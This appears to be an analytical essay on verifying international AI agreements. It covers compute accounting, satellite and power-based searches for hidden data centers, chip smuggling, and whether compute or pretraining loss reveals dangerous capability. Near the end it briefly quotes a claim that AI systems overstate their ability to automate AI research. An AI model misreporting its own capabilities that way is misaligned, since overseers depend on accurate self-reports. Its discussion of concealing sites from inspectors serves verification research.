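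For inference, the tolerance may be unnecessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the outputs of language models down to the last bit without slowing the original work. Software could even imitate one type of Nvidia chip on another. Because rounding errors depend on the exact software and hardware that produced an answer, they could help expose an operator that mixed undeclared requests with declared ones. The method works only if the operator supplies the right details and the software avoids certain unpredictable functions.

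A successful repeat shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To rule out other work, the inspector has to add up the declared work and check that it fills the available time, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. This is hard because the same chip may run at anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s declares a year of work at 40 percent of peak speed but can do it at 50 percent. It then has a fifth of the year to spare, enough for about 3 × 10^26 undeclared operations. If inspectors assume high efficiency to prevent this, an honest operator with poorly tuned software won't be able to account for all of its chips' time.

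Power readings can help limit how much work a chip could hide, but less than one might hope. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that re-running the declared work would cut the maximum hidden work on an A100 from 116 to 34 percent of the chip's capacity. This assumes that the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, which no available method can reliably establish. Without the clock speed, the maximum stays at about 100 percent. With further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the state of the chip, it falls to 6 percent.

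### Challenge inspections

Challenge inspections, like those the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, require an agreement that permits them, but no new technology. Inspectors could combine them with any of the methods above, for example by taking a larger sample of chips at the suspect site.

Short notice matters even more than at a nuclear site, because an operator can stop a computing job and delete its files in minutes.

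Inspectors can also talk to the staff. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, with every visit the same length so that an informant doesn't stand out. A government could still restrict the secret work to a few loyal people, which becomes easier as AI systems do more of the engineering.

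No figures exist for how often challenge inspections of AI sites would find real violations or disturb innocent sites. Both rates would depend mostly on the quality of the tips. When the evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues recommend a series of steps, from requesting an explanation up to temporarily shutting down the chips or imposing a partial penalty. However, each step uses up part of the response window.

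### Telling one kind of work from another

The methods above are best at detecting a single large training run that an agreement forbids. Such a run needs many chips for a long time, shows a recognizable repeating pattern and leaves copies of a growing model in memory. But Hendrycks and Khoja's proposed threshold is fully autonomous AI research, which could consist largely of inference, as models write code and plan experiments, along with many training runs too small to break a limit.

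Reinforcement learning falls in between. A model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Much of the computing is therefore inference. Shavit would like operators to commit to the training data in advance, but they can't do so here because the model creates the data during training. Baker and colleagues note that this also rules out a random data order, one of the main defenses against forged records.

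The power tests don't show whether a meter could identify this kind of work, because Gargiulo and Kulp sort computing into training, inference and non-AI work, with no separate class for reinforcement learning or automated research. Two identical models might well draw power in much the same way even if one were answering customers and the other designing its successor. Bandwidth limits wouldn't distinguish them either, since both mainly send text.

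To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine the content of the work. With an authentic record of a training run, it could check how much of the training used reinforcement learning, or test the finished model. With records of inference, it could rerun a sample of requests and use a trusted program to classify whether they were part of AI research. As with chips, the sample could be random. If 1 percent of requests belonged to a forbidden project, 300 random requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, provided the operator had recorded every request.

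The judgment could easily be wrong. A request to fix software may look the same whether it comes from a bank or an automated laboratory, and a research project split into thousands of small requests may show nothing unusual in any one of them. Nobody appears to have measured how often a program would miss automated research or mistake ordinary programming for it. A state that accepted power meters and chip counts might still refuse to let an inspector read this material.

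## Finding undeclared data centers

Checks on declared data centers do not cover projects at undeclared ones. A rival would have to find an undeclared data center before inspecting or attacking it.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for undeclared data centers is the part of an AI agreement most likely to fail. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the first two to stay feasible even if violations come to require much less computing, because inspectors can monitor chips one by one and only a few firms can make advanced ones. The search would get harder, because violations could then take place in small data centers, which look like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of those to check. Six of the eight proposals they compare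 would use satellites to look for hidden sites, but the proposals include no analysis of whether this would still work for smaller ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about a month at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and nine and a half months at a site with 10,000.

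### What gives a data center away

The research institute Epoch AI maps large data centers from satellite images, building permits and other public sources. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) names cooling equipment, which removes waste heat and usually stands outdoors, as a key feature that makes large sites discoverable.

The Federation of American Scientists describes the other visible signs in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The main halls are large, with flat and often pale roofs. Backup generators stand in evenly spaced rows along the walls, and a substation full of transformers usually sits nearby. Cooling towers form rectangular clusters with large round fans on top. Most of these features are visible in satellite images that anyone can buy, with each pixel covering 50 centimeters. A building of similar size with trucks and loading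 bays around it is probably a warehouse. The signs vary between countries. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, some substations are indoors because of the heat.

Construction is also hard to miss. The sites Epoch tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of building to reach one gigawatt of power, so a satellite that passes every few weeks can photograph the work many times. There would be far fewer chances to spot a much smaller site being set up inside an existing building.

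Infrared images can show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, has published one of an American data center in which the active chillers and transformers can be told apart from the idle ones.

It is much harder to judge from above what happens inside a building. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images are enough to tell an AI data center from any other kind, and think data centers may sometimes be hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power, argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. Epoch has since shown that counting and measuring the cooling fans allows rough estimates, though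 the true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Electricity records offer a second way to search. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's demand hardly changes. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts (MW). A government that is hiding a data center is also unlikely to hand over its utilities' records.

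Other sensors are less useful for searching. The heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the building, so intercepting a site's outside communications reveals little about that traffic. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or radio emissions can help with underground sites but must be close by. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see them as a way to confirm a suspicion about a particular place.

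### How small a site can be and still stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten work out how these signs fade as a site shrinks.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What it could pass for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very little else of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |

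A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square meters of floor. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses cooling equipment that is common on ordinary buildings, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

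The less power a data center uses, the more places there are with similar power use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The United States alone has millions of other businesses that might use 0.1 MW or more.

They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection drops sharply below that size. The direct evidence for this boundary comes from a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

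Four sites are a small sample. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real boundary could lie anywhere in that range. And it could include only sites that somebody had already found, which probably made it easier than a search for hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis of public data. They think it shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not that smaller sites are safe from an intelligence agency with better sensors and more time.

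The test also provides little evidence about how many buildings such a program would wrongly flag in a nationwide search. If it examined 100,000 buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check.

### When a state tries to hide the site

All of these estimates assume that nobody is disguising data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten say we can't rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. According to Epoch, the leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000, so a state might be able to hide a site that would have been among the world's largest two years earlier.

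This range is less certain than the figure for sites that aren't hidden. It comes from reasoning about which signs a state could suppress, without a trial in which one team hid a data center and another looked for it. Koopmanschap and Barten list concealment as a question that needs more research. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says that nobody had seriously investigated how easily a data center on the seabed could be detected, and considers how heat, sound and images might reveal one.

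### Counting chips to limit what could be hidden

An inspector can also start from the factories that make chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Outsiders can therefore estimate how many AI chips exist, subtract those they can account for, and get a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

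Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures. They write of 20.2 million chips, but they appear to mean H100-equivalents, since Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips is lower, because many newer chips each count as two or more H100s.

| Part of the world's AI chips | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
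| Traced to a named owner | 15.7 |
| Sold to companies in China | 1.12 |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

Most of the chips are easy to trace to an owner because few companies buy them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of them at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Many of the other owners are smaller cloud companies, laboratories and businesses that an investigator could probably identify. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that around a million chips are unaccounted for, and they use that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

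A cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about three days. The limit rules out a secret project comparable in size to the whole American industry, but it still allows ten secret sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

It also depends on knowing where the chips are, not just who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has located only 15 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch calculated that share in November 2025, when it had found about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites and put the world total at roughly 15 million. The same sites hold about 12 percent of 20.2 million. Epoch has been adding sites since then, but it says the ones it has mapped still hold a minority of the world's AI computing power. The rest aren't necessarily hidden, because Epoch looked only for very large sites and used only public sources. But a state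 planning sabotage needs to know which buildings hold the chips, and public sources show that for only a small part of the total.

The limit of a million also holds only if the known owners are honest. One percent of the five largest companies' combined holdings is about 140,000 H100-equivalents. If a government persuaded one of these companies to move that many to an undeclared site, the chips would still count as traced. The limit is therefore more useful for detecting smuggling than for detecting a state that works with its own industry.

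The total is uncertain as well. If Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million chips were 5 percent too low, another million would be unaccounted for. The count also leaves out smaller chip designers, and it begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers it covers. Chips also take time to reach a data center. Epoch estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million sold were running at the end of 2025, so several million may be in transit or awaiting installation at any moment, and a missing shipment could be mistaken for a late one for months.

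### What smuggling shows about chip accounting

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which is a real test of how well a government can track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Courts have yet to rule on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

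The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch's central guess is 25 percent, within a range of 10 to 80, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a check, Epoch estimated the total from the Chinese resale market, using reports on the number of sellers and how much each sold. That gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from cases of chips leaving legal supply chains. The agreement is encouraging, although both estimates have very wide ranges.

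Several kinds of records have exposed missing chips:

- Nvidia found about 86,000 of its chips at the sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, which had imported at least 136,000. The missing 50,000 are equal to about 111,000 H100s, though Epoch allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.
- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
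- C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to find at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought.

Records like these show that chips have gone missing, and sometimes who bought them, but rarely where they are running. Data centers also need other specialized equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking at the public statements and private documents of that equipment's suppliers, which might reveal a site even if the chips arrived in secret.

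If an agreement brought all new chips under control, inspectors would need to search only for chips that already existed when it began. That would help a good deal, because the total stock of chips is growing so quickly that older ones soon become a small share of it, but it would not help with chips hidden just before the agreement started.

### People who know

An undeclared data center needs people to design, build and maintain it, and to write the code. Any of them might talk to a foreign intelligence service, and some leave public traces, such as social media posts about a construction job. The service could also notice that well-known researchers had changed jobs and stopped publishing.

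A secret project is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reveals it within a year is about 10 percent with 10 people, 63 percent with 100, and almost 100 percent with 1,000. The chance per person might be far lower than 1 percent for loyal staff under close watch, or higher if the rival offered large rewards and safety abroad.

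Human sources are especially useful because they can explain what a site is for. An informant could say that an anonymous building holds AI chips and that its operators are running a forbidden project, which satellites cannot establish.

### Combining the signs

If several methods work independently, the chance that at least one finds a site is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…,

where each p is the chance that one method finds it. Suppose satellite images, electricity records, chip accounting and human sources each have a 40 percent chance. Together they find the site 87 percent of the time.

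Images and electricity records are only partly independent ways to find an undeclared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as independent because a site that looks like an ordinary building may still use a suspicious amount of power. But a site's cooling equipment and power use both depend on how many chips it has, so both methods are likely to miss a small site.

Concealment creates a similar link between the methods. Suppose half of all hidden sites belong to careless operators, and each method finds 75 percent of these. The other half belong to careful operators, and each method finds only 5 percent of these. Each method still finds 40 percent of sites overall, but the four together find 59 percent, instead of the 87 percent they would find if they succeeded independently. They find nearly all of the careless operators' sites and only 19 percent of the careful operators' sites.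 A major power's secret AI project would probably be run by a careful operator.

False alarms add up in the same way. Suppose each method wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent buildings, independently of the others, and the inspector checks 10,000 buildings. If one flag is enough to open an investigation, about 394 innocent buildings will be investigated. Requiring two flags cuts this to about 6 but lowers the chance of finding a real site from 87 to 52 percent, even when the methods are fully independent. An inspector with a right of entry could follow up on single flags, since a wrong guess only wastes a visit. A state that planned to respond with sabotage would have to wait for more flags and would therefore miss more real sites.

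MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic. It concludes that a combination of methods would make it highly unlikely that a violator could keep a training run secret by spreading it across many small sites. But it assumes that an international agreement has already put computing under close control, which would give inspectors many more records to compare than an intelligence agency has today.

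### How long a search might take

No published study appears to estimate how long it would take to detect a covert AI project. The nearest figures come from *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to put their chips in jointly monitored data centers. The group estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent confidence range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is large because the scenario assumes that the world will by then have many times more chips than it has now.

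That estimate covers only the diversion of the chips. It leaves out the chance that someone would discover the project once it was running. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

The scenario estimates that a hidden project with 1.5 percent of existing chips would need more than a decade to produce an AI system that gave its owner a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote small parts of the scenario. If that is right, even a slow search would probably find the project in time. But the scenario's agreement also limits research on better algorithms, which a hidden project could otherwise copy. Without such limits, the project might need much less time.

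The next table shows what different rates of discovery would mean if the chance were the same every month.

| Chance of discovery each month | Found within 3 months | Found within a year | Time until discovery is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 22% | 34 months |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 14 months |
| 20% | 49% | 93% | 3 months |

If the chance of discovery is 5 percent a month, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about a 61 percent chance of finishing a run of 10^26 operations undetected. A site with 100,000 would be easier to spot, but it would need to stay hidden for only a month once it was running. Discovery would probably be most likely during construction, when trucks, cranes and hundreds of workers are on the site. After that, a rival would have to find a finished building that changes very little from one image to the next.

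## Whether compute reveals that an AI project has crossed a threshold

Compute, which can mean either the operations a project uses or the chips that perform them, is only a proxy for capability. Even an inspector who correctly counted every chip in a rival's country would know only how much computation the rival could carry out, and would have to infer what its AI systems can do.

### How a perfect count can mislead

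Developers get different results from the same compute. One with better methods may cross the sabotage threshold with fewer operations than the inspector expects and go undetected. Another may use a huge cluster to forecast the weather or answer customers' questions, setting off a false alarm.

Suppose the typical project that has crossed the threshold uses 5.6 times as much compute as the typical project that hasn't, and that compute within each group commonly varies by a factor of about three in either direction. A compute limit then works exactly as well as the noisy test in the earlier section on false alarms, where a violation raised the reading by 1.5 standard deviations. If 5 percent of compliant projects exceed the limit, 56 percent of the projects that have crossed the threshold stay under it. Counting the chips repeatedly wouldn't improve the test, as averaging several readings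 did in the earlier section, because the variation comes from real differences between projects.

The errors grow as AI methods improve. The last two rows below show this, assuming that a year of progress lets a project cross the threshold with a third of the compute while compliant projects use as much as before.

| Compute limit | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original limit, original methods | 5% | 56% |
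| Original limit, better methods | 5% | 86% |
| Limit cut to a third, better methods | 24% | 56% |

### The dispute over observability

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argued against relying on these signs. Arnold accepts that states should watch chips, compute and data centers, but thinks that new algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn from less data could matter just as much. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and prepare to sabotage a bid for superintelligence when China was only building a national cloud service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first.

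Arnold's real example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company built it with far less money and infrastructure than American companies were spending on their leading models, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The case is good evidence that a developer's hardware is a poor guide to what it can do. It is weaker evidence that a state could overtake all others undetected, because DeepSeek was catching up with OpenAI, which had released a similar kind of model four months earlier. But a state might hide a forbidden system, whereas DeepSeek announced its success.

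Arnold also worries that progress could come too fast for rivals to react, that many laboratories at many sites would stretch intelligence services, and that spying on a rival's AI looks much like stealing it. A state might spread false information to seem less advanced than it is. Scattered laboratories seem a less serious problem for the largest projects, since a handful of American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power.

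To reduce the errors, Arnold would have states track more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy. But satellites can't detect algorithms, so a rival would learn about them mainly from spies, which brings back the tension that Arnold warns about. Every extra indicator can also raise false alarms.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* attributes the problem to the choice of threshold. A red line is useful only if a rival must cross it to get what it wants and others can see when it does. Hendrycks prefers to draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, but it is hard to see when a developer crosses that line. Systems that write software on their own are acceptable, and they are close to automating research. A developer can also close that gap in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack.

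Drawing the line at the abilities that make automated research possible would help only a little. A model built to be the best programmer on the market also gets better at AI research, so such a line would catch ordinary commercial work. Abilities are also hard to judge, especially for a foreign government watching from a distance. Developers themselves can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, for example, and a model can improve considerably after its main training as people find better ways to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that covert sabotage is easy to hide because the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. The same unpredictability makes it harder for an inspector to tell whether a project has crossed the line.

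In their reply to Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja rightly say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, so the difficulty of observing rival projects doesn't justify an unrestrained race. But the threat of sabotage may still fail, because a rival that expects to go unnoticed has little reason to hold back. A false alarm also does more harm when a state has prepared to act on it.

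Hendrycks and Khoja's other answer is more useful. If intelligence recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as the threshold, they write, inspections could help states commit to earlier thresholds with wider safety margins. They agree that a term as empty as "AGI" would not shape anyone's behavior, and they expect continuing talks to make vague lines more precise. This puts them closer to MIRI than the dispute suggests, since both would move to an earlier line if nobody can observe the late one. MIRI would move much further, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja want to leave room for everything short of the most dangerous work, but a line closer to that work requires inspectors to know more about capability.

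### What falling costs do to a compute limit

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, has fallen about 13-fold a year. For Epoch AI, they looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and slow to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

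The 13-fold figure describes the yearly fall in the price of using a finished model, so it doesn't show that the compute needed to train a dangerous system falls as fast. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, and when they drop that extra charge, the model still needs as many chips as before. Estimates of the price decline also vary widely with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted posted prices for quality and found that they fell by only about half in a year. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write out much more reasoning before they answer.

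For training, *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a more direct estimate. In models up to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer two years from now could match the performance of today's 10^26-operation run with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. At the 22-month rate, it would need about 4.7 × 10^25. Smaller runs take more chip inspections to catch. Under Shavit's sampling plan, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 13 times as many as one of 1.3 × 10^26.

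If the threshold is automated research, the compute needed to run a system also matters. Suppose a state needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today to run enough AI researchers to cross the threshold. If that requirement fell threefold a year, about 11,000 would be enough in two years, which is close to the size below which even an undisguised data center becomes hard to find. If it fell 13-fold a year, about 7,700 would be enough in one year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer chip trail the frontier by a year or less. One copy of a model is far from an automated laboratory, but this finding also suggests that the compute needed to run a given level of capability is falling.

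Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, which weakens a fixed compute limit more than it weakens compute as a sign of who is ahead. Leading companies have used better methods to do more, and they keep buying chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also found that added compute had contributed more to past progress than better algorithms had. A state that wanted to overtake everyone would therefore probably still need a very large site, though one that only wanted to reach the level others had reached a year or two before might not.

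Measuring compute in H100-equivalents can also mislead inspectors, because the unit measures peak arithmetic, while running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI calculates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An inspector who assumed that the two grew at the same rate would have underestimated the capacity for running agents at the end of that year by more than 40 percent.

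### What the pretraining figures show

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models, which are a closer measure of capability than a chip count. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. At a loss of 0.7, a model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 50 percent. OpenAI's chief scientist released the losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) to encourage developers to base shared safety standards on them.

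*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The usual formulas relating loss to compute would predict a slowdown, because each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

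A rival would want to know whether OpenAI had used much more compute or found better methods, since only the first is likely to be visible from outside. The loss curve alone can't settle this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used compute that it could have used earlier. gw offers this as a default hypothesis, not an established fact. If it is right, OpenAI had the chips before its models improved, and a rival counting them would have seen no unusual change in February.

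The sudden change might also be partly an artifact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of test data.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz attributes nearly all the progress in that period to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

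Capability indexes and loss show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 loss fell sharply while Epoch's index and another one stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A rival that followed only one of these measures would have missed a large change in the other.

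### Models that outsiders have not seen

Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The article, on the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies, including debates about whether to keep future models for internal use only. The internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

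A rival that judged American AI by the products on sale would therefore underestimate it. Outsiders can't say by how much, because "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. The products would become an even worse guide if companies stopped releasing their best models.

The article doesn't suggest that these models would escape a check on compute. The companies trained them on chips, possibly at well-known sites. But a rival monitoring those sites could see a large run finish without learning how strong the resulting model was.

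The article is encouraging in another respect for anyone who relies on intelligence, because more than two dozen people were willing to talk to a reporter, and a foreign spy might have learned as much. The companies have also shown some of what these models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and OpenAI published loss data that include an internal model. Pachocki acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. A secret government project would have no customers to attract and fewer people who might talk, so such evidence could be much scarcer.

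### Choosing where to draw the line

The next table compares four possible thresholds by who could observe them, how early, and with what errors.

| Threshold | Who could observe it | How early | A likely miss | A likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute held | Satellite analysts, investigators of chip sales, inspectors | During construction, often more than a year before full use | A dangerous system that needs few chips | A large cloud service |
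| Training compute | Inspectors with records or sensors on site; outsiders can only estimate a maximum | During the run | An efficient run, or gains made after training | A large run for a harmless purpose |
| Measured capability | The developer, testers it admits, spies who see the results | Usually after much of the training | An unreleased model | A model that does well on tests but poorly at real work |
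| Research automation | Staff, spies, inspectors who can read the work | When it is already happening | A project that keeps a few people involved | Ordinary automated programming |

Outsiders can already estimate the total compute at some foreign sites. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center. If the rule were a limit on chips, an inspector could almost always tell whether a rival had broken it but still often be wrong about whether the rival was dangerous.

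A state that knows the limit can stay below it and expect to be left alone, even if the limit also rules out harmless work. But the state then gives up useful AI systems, which adds to the temptation to cheat. The bigger difficulty is that the inspector's leaders may not want to attack a data center that has too many chips but seems to be serving customers. Suppose again that an attack lowers the inspector's payoff by 20, and stopping a dangerous project raises it by 100. If one in ten projects over the limit is dangerous, attacking a proven violator lowers the inspector's payoff by 10 on average. At least one in five would have to be dangerous for the attack to be worthwhile, unless the inspector also wanted to protect its reputation for carrying out threats.

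A limit on training compute tracks the danger more closely because it distinguishes a large training run from a large cloud service. Efficiency gains weaken this limit in particular, so the parties would have to lower it regularly. They would also have to decide how to count the compute used in reinforcement learning, much of which goes into generating answers.

The threat of sabotage is ultimately about capability, but capability is hard to measure and the results come late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month-old result would be too low by a factor of about three. They also report that capabilities are getting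 harder to measure. High scores can also overstate capability. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that lead its capability index.

Pachocki proposes limits, based on loss "and other measurements," that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. Developers track loss throughout pretraining, so they would get a warning earlier than if they tested only the finished model. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

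In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan responded for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan finds loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's account of Anthropic's position, a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Loss per token also isn't comparable between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), the LessWrong user Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. Scoring every model on the same text, per character, would remove that difference. A foreign inspector would still need access to the model, or a reason to trust the developer's figures.

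Research automation is the threshold most directly tied to a sudden lead, and it is the hardest to detect. Full autonomy may also be the wrong place to set the threshold. If AI does its share of the research so fast that only the human share takes any time, automating half of the work doubles the speed of research, and automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. On these assumptions, a project could reach that speed while people still did a tenth of the work, though in practice a shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow it somewhat.

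The speed of progress isn't a reliable sign of automation. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, and some people credited AI agents that help write the company's code. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was instead getting the boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. What AI systems say about their own abilities may not be reliable either. Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that AI can't automate AI research yet, "but it will claim otherwise".

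A state could set a fairly low limit on compute to decide which sites to investigate, and sabotage only those where it found evidence of a forbidden capability or of heavily automated research. A harmless cloud service that exceeded the limit would then be investigated instead of attacked, so the state could tolerate the many false alarms a low limit would produce. This works only if the rival lets inspectors in or spies can get close enough to judge the work. Otherwise, the state would have to use a chip count to decide whether to attack.

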